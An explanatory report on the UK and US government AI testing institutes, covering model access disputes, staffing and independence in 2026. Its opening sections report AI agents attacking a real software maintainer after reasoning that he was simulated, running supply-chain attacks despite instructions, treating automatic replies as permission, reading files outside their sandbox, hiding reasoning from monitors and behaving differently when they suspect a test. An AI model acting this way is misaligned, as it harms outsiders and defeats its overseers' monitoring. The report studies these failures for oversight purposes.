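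In its own analysis, Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in something like motivated reasoning. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish its task, but they couldn't check this because they lacked the necessary information about Anthropic's training.

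A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may let an attack through if the agent has wrongly reasoned that the target isn't real. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident for this reason. Network controls don't depend on the agent's reasoning, so they are probably the more reliable of the institute's corrections.

### Turning the incident into a test

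The institute also based an evaluation for other models on the incident. Staff used an automated process to generate 100 simulated hacking challenges in which an agent has already failed several times and could attack an outsider to make progress. They first reported results on 28 September, two months after the incident, from a test of GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The simulation in OpenAI's system card had produced malicious actions in 12% of runs, so the rate depends heavily on the set-up. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written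 in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

In October, Järviniemi and colleagues reported results for eight models. They counted attempts to deliver malicious code as well as completed attacks, which is why Astra's figure is slightly higher.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
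| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

These runs give a much better comparison than the July counts, because no agent could find what another had left behind. Mythos 5 again misbehaved far more often than Sol. The runs still aren't fully independent, since the researchers repeated each of the 100 challenges up to five times.

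GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have zeros in the table, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have attacked. Opus 5.5 mostly objected to the attack itself, which is more encouraging. However, the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from better recognition of tests.

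With Astra, the error could run in the opposite direction. In 89% of its runs, the model correctly wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it may have attacked more readily because it thought nobody would suffer. But in July, Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated when they were real people. OpenAI reports that its models expressed the same belief in 0.76% of the ordinary internal traffic it examined. Drawing directly on the institute's mistake, Järviniemi and colleagues now advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

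A test based on past incidents will mostly catch failures that resemble them. The institute acknowledged in its Astra report that the problem of finding new kinds of failure before they cause harm remains unsolved.

### A new set-up error

The Zero Energy results in December show that one correction worked and another was not enough. Staff ran every evaluation with the internet off, but they had misconfigured a router in the simulated network, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models effectively began with an attacker's foothold but no passwords.

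The mistake made the task easier, so the perfect score overstates how well the models would do from outside the network. It casts little doubt on their ability once inside, where they still had to invent new techniques to get past the defences. The institute published the error with the results and plans to test both starting positions separately in the next version. Nobody outside the simulation was at risk this time. But the institute had promised after July to check more carefully that tasks worked as intended, and it either missed this fault or found it too late.

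Nearly everything known about these errors comes from the institute, just as most accounts of repaired models come from their developers. Anthropic has also examined the July transcripts, but it made the model that did most of the damage. The institute has been sharing the transcripts with METR, a non-profit evaluator, for an independent review. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published that review.

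## Does access without legal force last?

Voluntary access has lasted three years in Britain, with interruptions. Developers were slow to grant it at first, and in 2025 Google gave the UK institute an important model only after releasing it. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two companies to keep their new models from British testers. Access returned the following month, but British ministers had to rely on persuasion to restore it.

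### Promises and early delays

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. At the Bletchley summit that November, governments accepted a role in testing the next generation of models (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Leading developers supported the plan, but it had no legal force and didn't specify which models they would hand over or how long before release.

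Those gaps soon caused trouble. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that developers wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if testers found a risk. In April Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute their latest models before release. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to do. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, said his company's main relationship was with the American institute.

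The next round of promises did little to commit companies to working with Britain. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Examples of suitable evaluators included independent testers, the company's home government, and other bodies its home government considered appropriate. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so either could show its models only to American officials and still say it had kept its promise.

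Access improved anyway. According to Clark, the UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024. The American agreements of August 2024 were also voluntary memoranda of understanding. The UK and US institutes had already signed an agreement in April to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*.

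### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and labelled it experimental. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller report at the end of April. The fuller report mentioned external testers but did not name them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google then told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute, but only after the March release.

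Google maintained that it was honouring its commitments. That is arguable, since the Seoul text let companies decide which outside evaluations were appropriate. The "experimental" label is a weaker defence. If a developer can release a model to the public and call it an experiment, it can delay government testing until the model already has many users.

Google said in November 2025 that it had given the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3. The letter may have helped, though Google might have given access without it.

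### September and October 2026

Access was at its best in spring 2026. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had both Mythos and Fable before their release. By then the Commerce Department had imposed its export controls on both models, three days after Fable 5 launched, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from RUSI, a British defence think tank.

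On 1 September Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5.1 went on general sale with strict safeguards, and Mythos 5.1 went to approved users with looser ones. Anthropic didn't give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before the launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the Financial Times' claim that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro makes that doubtful. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* claims only that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

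The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a September letter to a Commons committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. He also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He argued that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

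On 22 September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior American official gave Politico two reasons for wanting the US to review models first. The companies were American, and the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with Astra, which British staff had tested before release only weeks earlier, unless American testers had finished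 with it first or OpenAI had not followed the policy.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

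### Which models the institute received

After the reversal, the UK institute, METR and a private evaluator, Frontier Design, tested Anthropic's next flagship, the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, before its release on 9 November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI said the institute had also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that staff ran both Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the renewed access went well beyond what customers get.

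The record for late September is less clear. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the model's outside testers but doesn't mention the UK institute. It doesn't present the two names as a full list.

| Release | Did the UK institute have it before launch? |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | No; Google shared it afterwards |
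| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes, according to a minister |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | No for Mythos 5.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 22 September 2026 | Unclear; the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI to wait |
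| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 | Unclear; Narayan confirmed on 12 October that tests were under way |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November 2026 | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Yes, according to OpenAI |

An institute can lose access because the developer decides not to share, because the developer's home government steps in, or because the release date leaves no time for testing. A British or European access law would help with some of these problems much more than others.

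### When the developer decides

Google seems to have made its own decision to hand over Gemini 2.5 Pro late, since no government is known to have asked for the delay. An access law would probably have worked in this case, because Google has customers and staff in Britain and the EU, and the risk of a fine would have given its managers a reason to involve the testers earlier. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, also saw a need for such a law in the Mythos 5.1 dispute. He wrote that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

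To enforce the law, the EU would need a company to act against, and it has one in Anthropic Ireland. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names that company as the provider of Anthropic's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area, so the Commission can send a demand to Dublin even though the model runs on American computers.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to the system card. If Anthropic sold Fable 5.1 in Europe, the Commission could argue that the underlying model was already on the market and ask for it without the extra safeguards. Anthropic might reply that Europe had no claim on Mythos 5.1 because it had offered that version only to American organisations, but the Commission could still point to the shared weights. With that argument, officials would get access to the model after 1 September. To give them access earlier,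 legislators would have to write a duty that begins before a model goes on sale, and the developer could still respond by launching late in Europe or Britain.

### When Washington steps in

Anthropic has never publicly explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1, but the evidence suggests that the US government played a part. In its announcement, the company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the government to give international partners access as quickly as possible. The Next Web reports that British officials saw the decision as part of a wider shift by American companies towards the Trump administration's position.

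After June's export controls, the company might have kept a new model in its home country without being asked, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it had acted on an order.

The value of a foreign access law depends on how firmly Washington acts. As far as anyone has reported, Washington made a request in September, not an order. If British law had required access, a company that wanted to keep working with Britain could have told the White House that it had no choice. With only a voluntary agreement, it had no legal duty to cite if its own government was displeased.

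An American export control, by contrast, could forbid a company to show a model to foreigners even if British law required it to do so. The company would then have to break one of the two laws. British ministers could fine it or keep the model off the British market, but they couldn't make engineers in San Francisco open an account that American officials had ordered them to close. The company would almost certainly obey the American government, which can prosecute its executives and shut down its main operations.

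An access law might also make the diplomacy harder. President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" the same week Politico reported the request. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that British-led testing could look like a foreign attempt to govern American technology. He called any British strategy that relies on the testing institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

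The remedy for this kind of loss is an agreement between governments. The two institutes' 2024 partnership covered shared access to models, but it didn't stop the White House from making its request. A stronger version could name the UK institute as a partner that receives models at the same time as American testers, under the same security rules. In return, Britain can offer the work of its institute, which has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, according to Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Washington therefore also loses information when British testers are shut out.

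The EU's experience suggests that governments with legal powers still have to negotiate for access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and it still had no access to Mythos 5.1. ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, so this doesn't show what the AI Office could obtain with a formal demand. But the EU, a large market with an AI law in force, had no better access that month than Britain.

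### When there is too little time

Lack of time probably doesn't explain the Mythos 5.1 case, because Anthropic found time for other outside testers. According to its system card, the private firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards, and another firm, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts. METR tested the model's ability to speed up AI research. The institute could presumably have done something useful in that time too.

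Elsewhere, lack of time often limits testing. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and called its evaluation preliminary. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

The shortage gets worse when governments review a model one after another. Suppose a developer has a nearly finished model 40 days before launch. If American officials take the full 30 days that the June order allows and the UK institute must wait for them to finish, it gets ten days, including weekends. It could finish its light tests and perhaps a standard round, but not elevated testing. If both governments started together, the institute could have all 40 days without delaying the launch.

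An access law helps here only if it sets a minimum testing period, since a company could otherwise comply by sending the model the night before launch. Twenty business days would be long enough for most tests. Legislators could let developers make small changes to the model during that time and require a shorter retest after large ones. The developer would still control the launch date in its own country, so British testers might be examining a model that Americans were already using.

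### How much the lost weeks mattered

Defenders of voluntary access can point out that it was restored quickly. The reported reversal came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, and the Telegraph's report came only 17 days after Politico's. Britain could not have passed an access bill in that time. The institute also had access to at least six of the ten 2026 releases in the table before launch, though the table leaves out some smaller ones. De Zoete's point about capability jumps also has some force. Mythos 5.1 was an improved version of Mythos 5, which the institute already knew well. In one of Anthropic's tests, the new model built working attacks on Firefox in 98% of attempts, compared with 88% for the old one.

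The July incident made it worth testing whether Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, would also attack real people, in addition to how well it could hack. Anthropic's system card gave further reasons to test the model's behavior. An outside tester had seen it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, which Anthropic rated as low in severity. Anthropic also found the model unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning revealed and at completing hidden side tasks without detection.

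The October results from Järviniemi and colleagues were mostly reassuring, since Mythos 5.1 almost never tried to deliver malicious code. They also covered Opus 5.5, so British-designed tests were eventually run on both of the models that Anthropic had reportedly held back. But both models were already in use by then. If Mythos 5.1 had behaved like its predecessor, Anthropic's customers would have been using it for weeks before anyone published a warning.

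Counting the models tested also gives every release equal weight. If governments hold back the models they consider most sensitive, an institute could test nine releases in ten and still miss the most important one. The 2026 record doesn't clearly show this pattern, since the institute received Mythos Preview and later GPT-6.2 Astra, both among the year's strongest hacking models. But the White House's stated reason for the September request suggests it, because a government that wants to secure its own systems first has most reason to delay a model that is exceptionally good at breaking into them.

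Narayan said that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and he didn't claim that the new arrangement was secure. He was still very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models, and the two big launches in November supported his prediction.

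## Can institutes keep their expertise and independence?

Access to a model is of little use unless an institute has people who know how to test it and are free to report what they find. Britain hired such people quickly and has let them publish a good deal. The US centre also has strong researchers, but it has lost two directors since April 2026, and in June White House officials told it to stop publishing its test results.

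### How Britain built its team

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to lead the taskforce that became the UK institute, the science department had one AI researcher. Less than a year later he had more than 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By February 2026 the institute had about 200 staff, although that figure seems to include people who aren't researchers.

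Some of the people who set up research at the UK's AI Safety Institute came from AI developers. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, a research director, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies and to the people it hoped to recruit.

The institute can't match developers' salaries, but it pays far more than an ordinary civil service job. In 2025 it advertised pay of about £145,000 a year for its most senior researchers. More than half of that was an allowance for technical skills, added to a standard salary.

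Comparisons with the US centre give a rough idea of the UK institute's budget. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the US centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure, which implies $80 million for Britain. Transformer counted about $15 million for the US centre this year, because it included half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, and put the UK institute's funding at almost six times as much, or just under $90 million. The two accounts roughly agree on Britain, at £60 million to £67 million a year, and differ mainly in whether they count the loan.

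The cost of computing power is harder to estimate because the institute shares it. In 2024 the government was investing £1.5 billion in computing for the public sector and universities together. But some tests are cheap to run. A median run of the Zero Energy test cost $168, so all 12 runs would cost about $2,000 at that price. For tests like this, the larger expense is probably paying people to build the simulated network and read the agents' records.

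The institute has shared part of this expertise through Inspect, free software it released in May 2024 for setting up tests, scoring them and keeping detailed logs. More than 240 people have contributed to it, and a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months, and METR built its testing platform on Inspect.

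The Engineering Playbook, released in 2026, explains how to set up the systems needed to run tests. It covers how to isolate an agent more or less strictly depending on how dangerous the work is, how to record and pay for calls to developers' models, and how to host the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer. A government setting up its own institute could start from these instructions, and the methods would remain available if the British team broke up.

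Shared software can hide scoring errors from its users. In the first joint exercise, three institutes discovered a scoring fault because their results for the same model differed. If they all score answers with the same code, a fault in that code gives them the same wrong number, and they have no reason to look for it. Evaluators who use Inspect should therefore check some results with separate software.

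### The move to the centre of government

On 21 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, split up the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, as part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The institute's findings now go to people who are also responsible for promoting the use of AI. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) gave the Cabinet Office responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use more AI. A new AI Taskforce in the same office is to find ways for AI to increase growth.

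Hogarth, who still chairs the institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called abolishing the department "a big mistake". The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that a new department costs at least £15 million to set up and much more in lost work.

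The move didn't visibly harm the institute's output. In the ten weeks that followed, the institute handled the July incident, rebuilt its test environment and tested GPT-6 Astra. But it's too early to rule out Hogarth's fear, since specialists who dislike a reorganisation may take months to find another job.

A more certain loss came at the end of September, when Leung gave up her full-time posts as the institute's technology chief and the prime minister's adviser on AI for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). While she held both jobs, she could take test results directly to the prime minister. But because one person held both, the institute lost its senior technologist and its best connection to him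 at the same time.

### Turnover and silence at the US centre

Congress gave the US centre $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, while models became far more capable and more numerous. Transformer's comparison of staff numbers suggests that the centre has at most 60-odd people. It still has some of Washington's best technical talent, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

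Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the centre could use more money. He said testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector, and he wanted to bring them into government for "tours of duty". Congressman Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the bill to give the centre a legal footing, thinks the centre needs nearly $100 million a year. His bill would provide $20 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

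The centre has had more trouble keeping leaders than finding researchers. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. The Hindustan Times reported that some officials thought the real reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman, who already ran NIST, the centre's parent agency, then became the centre's acting director.

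The centre's public record began to shrink in May. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit new models for testing. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Hindustan Times reported that White House officials had ordered the deletion while they finished the president's executive order on testing.

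After the president signed the order in June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. They presented this as a pause while agencies carried out the order. Some of their colleagues in the administration were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

The halt has had exceptions. On 23 July UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, and NIST has kept issuing CAISI's guidance for testers. But the guidance covers how to test a model, so customers can't learn from it whether a particular American model is safe.

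Congressman Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to explain the halt on 13 August. He also asked about the lost directors and the deleted announcement. Khanna was particularly concerned that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, because the president had asked for that research in his own AI Action Plan.

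That detail makes a struggle inside the government over who controls testing a more likely explanation for the halt than a wish only to protect American companies. An administration with only that aim would have kept publishing unflattering reports about Chinese companies.

In October and November, reports based on unnamed sources described the White House taking more direct control of the centre. On 12 October CNA carried a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally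 to one of its offices.

### Capture and political control

People worry about two threats to an institute's independence. One is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees. The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, argues that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The other threat is political control, in which elected leaders or their appointees steer the overseer, and the companies may dislike the result as much as anyone.

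Some political control over an institute is proper in a democracy, because voters can remove ministers but not researchers. A minister can properly tell an institute to study cyberattacks before bias. Control becomes dangerous when politicians hide or change findings, or dismiss people for producing them.

Regulatory capture is easy to allege, so Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a strict test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the shift.

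The American halt on publication fails the last part of that test. The public lost assessments it had an interest in reading, but no developer is known to have asked for the halt. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's role and called for it to have more money and duties. Events at the centre since April therefore look like political control.

OpenAI's support doesn't prove that the centre was independent of OpenAI. A company might well prefer a friendly tester without powers to a security agency that could delay its releases. Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might now mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry. If so, the industry would have captured the centre through the government's control over it, but there is no public evidence that this has happened.

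The argument that developers have captured Britain's institute rests mostly on conditions that could lead to capture. Staff move in both directions between government and developers, and a researcher who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason not to embarrass it now. The same happens in the United States, where Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards.

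A subtler risk is "cultural capture", in which officials absorb an industry's outlook because they admire its people and spend time with them, even if nobody offers them a job. The legal scholar James Kwak describes it in the same book as Carpenter and Moss's test. UK testers met OpenAI's engineers about once a week in the summer of 2025. Those meetings led to repaired safeguards, but they are also the kind of contact Kwak describes.

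The usual defence of hiring from industry is that few people outside the developers have trained a frontier model or attacked its safeguards, and a team without that experience would be independent but easy to fool. This is a good reason to hire from industry, but it doesn't address the worry about where staff go next. Kratsios's tours of duty would make it normal for them to return to industry.

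Dependence on developers for access is a stronger reason for suspicion, because it affects all staff, wherever they worked before. In September 2026, after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes no criticism of the company from the spokesperson, though a government with a legal right to the model could have complained.

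UK ministers also hope to benefit commercially from the companies the institute tests. In February 2025, the science department's release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both the institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. In the US, the conflict is within the testing body itself, which NIST describes as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Neither arrangement proves that anyone softened a finding, but in both countries a bad test result could upset a business partner.

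The best evidence against capture in Britain is what the institute has published. It named the models when it reported on Mythos 5's attacks in July and on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulations, and a captured institute would be unlikely to have done either. But it could not easily have kept the July incident secret, because it had already had to warn outsiders about it. In its trends report, where it had more choice, it left the models unnamed. Private agreements about what an institute may publish can have the same effect as capture, even if nobody means harm, because they stop customers from comparing developers and let careless ones escape blame.

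### What closeness to power brings

Supporters of placing an institute near the top of government expect this to bring it money and attention, and Britain's institute has had the attention. Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), sent by the institute's two directors in late November, warned him about human control. The directors also told him that AI systems able to improve themselves without people had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times. Burnham cited the letter in Parliament and set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

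The letter is an unusually clear case of an institute's advice reaching a leader. But it became public because Burnham asked the institute to publish it, as 10 Downing Street said. A prime minister who found the same warning inconvenient could have ignored it and kept it private.

The American experience is less encouraging. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's model could do, and his office seems to have tested the model days before the government's ban took it offline in June. According to Transformer, those tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers. Moving staff into the White House could give their results more weight next time. The move hasn't yet brought the centre more money, because Congress sets its budget, which was still $10 million in November.

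### Design choices

Governments can protect an institute in several ways, and the troubles of 2026 give some idea of how much each would have helped.

| Design choice | UK institute | US centre | What it would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A host at arm's length from ministers | No; it sits in the Cabinet Office | No; it sits in a Commerce Department agency | The disruption of Britain's July move |
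| Legal footing | Promised in 2025 | In a bill | Perhaps the informal transfer of control to the White House |
| Fixed-term director | No term in law | No term in law | Burns's removal, but not a freely chosen resignation |
| Protected budget | No | No | None of the disputes about leaders or reports |
| Duty to publish | No | No | The June halt |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | General civil service rules | General federal ethics law | Any honest doubts about Burns's ties to Anthropic |
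| Scrutiny by legislators | Committees question ministers and the director | Democrats' letters go unanswered | The lack of any explanation |

Moving the centre to another department would help less than its supporters hope. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy or the State Department, partly because the Commerce Department exists to help business. The Energy Department has supercomputers and national security experience, so the tests might improve. But the president controls every department, and Cairncross could have telephoned the Energy Department just as easily. In Britain, ministers could more easily have left the institute alone when they rearranged their departments if it had been an agency with its own board.

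A law establishing an institute protects its independence mainly through its other provisions. A statute that only listed the centre's duties would have made it harder to abolish, but officials could still have dismissed its director and stopped its reports. A fixed term would have protected Burns if the law had also limited the reasons for dismissing him. American courts may reject such limits. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, although that official could punish companies and so had much more power than a director who only tests and advises.

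Guaranteeing the $10 million budget wouldn't help much on its own either, because even the president's science adviser considers it too small. Congress would need to raise it first. Several years of secure funding would then help with recruitment, because researchers are more likely to leave well-paid jobs for posts that will still exist in three years.

Conflict-of-interest rules have to balance independence against recruitment. An institute could bar new staff from testing their former employer's models for a year. Burns could then have led the centre while a deputy handled Anthropic. The institute could also make departing staff wait before joining a company whose models they had recently tested. If the waiting period covered every developer, many good candidates wouldn't apply, so the institute would probably have to limit it to particular companies or pay people while they waited.

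A duty to publish would do the most to protect an institute's independence, because it would guard against pressure from both developers and government officials. The institute would have to release its main results within, say, 60 days of a model's launch. If it withheld anything, it would have to publish a notice giving the subject of the test, the reason and the name of the official who made the decision. Methods that would help an attacker could stay secret. A developer couldn't quietly persuade the institute to drop a bad result, and a White House official who blocked a report would be publicly named. Some developers might share less with an institute under such a duty, which is another argument for a legal right of access.

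The duty would have to be set in law, because a department can rewrite its own policies. The Commerce Department's scientific integrity policy included commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data. The centre's reports stopped in June 2026, while those commitments were still in force. The department removed the commitments on 19 August, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Senator Wyden's office (2026) said the change puts the work of NIST and other bodies at risk.

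Somebody outside the executive must also be able to enforce the duty, and recent attempts to get information have gone badly. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for documents about the secret testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

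Members of Congress have had no more success. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained in October that the Commerce Department hadn't formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) gives her new deadline as 6 November. Her requests covered the whole department, but Khanna's questions about the centre went to the same secretary. Members of the minority party can't issue a subpoena without help from the majority.

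British MPs got information more easily in September, when the institute's director wrote to a Commons committee about Mythos 5.1. The committee couldn't obtain the model, but it had an answer on the record within weeks of the launch.
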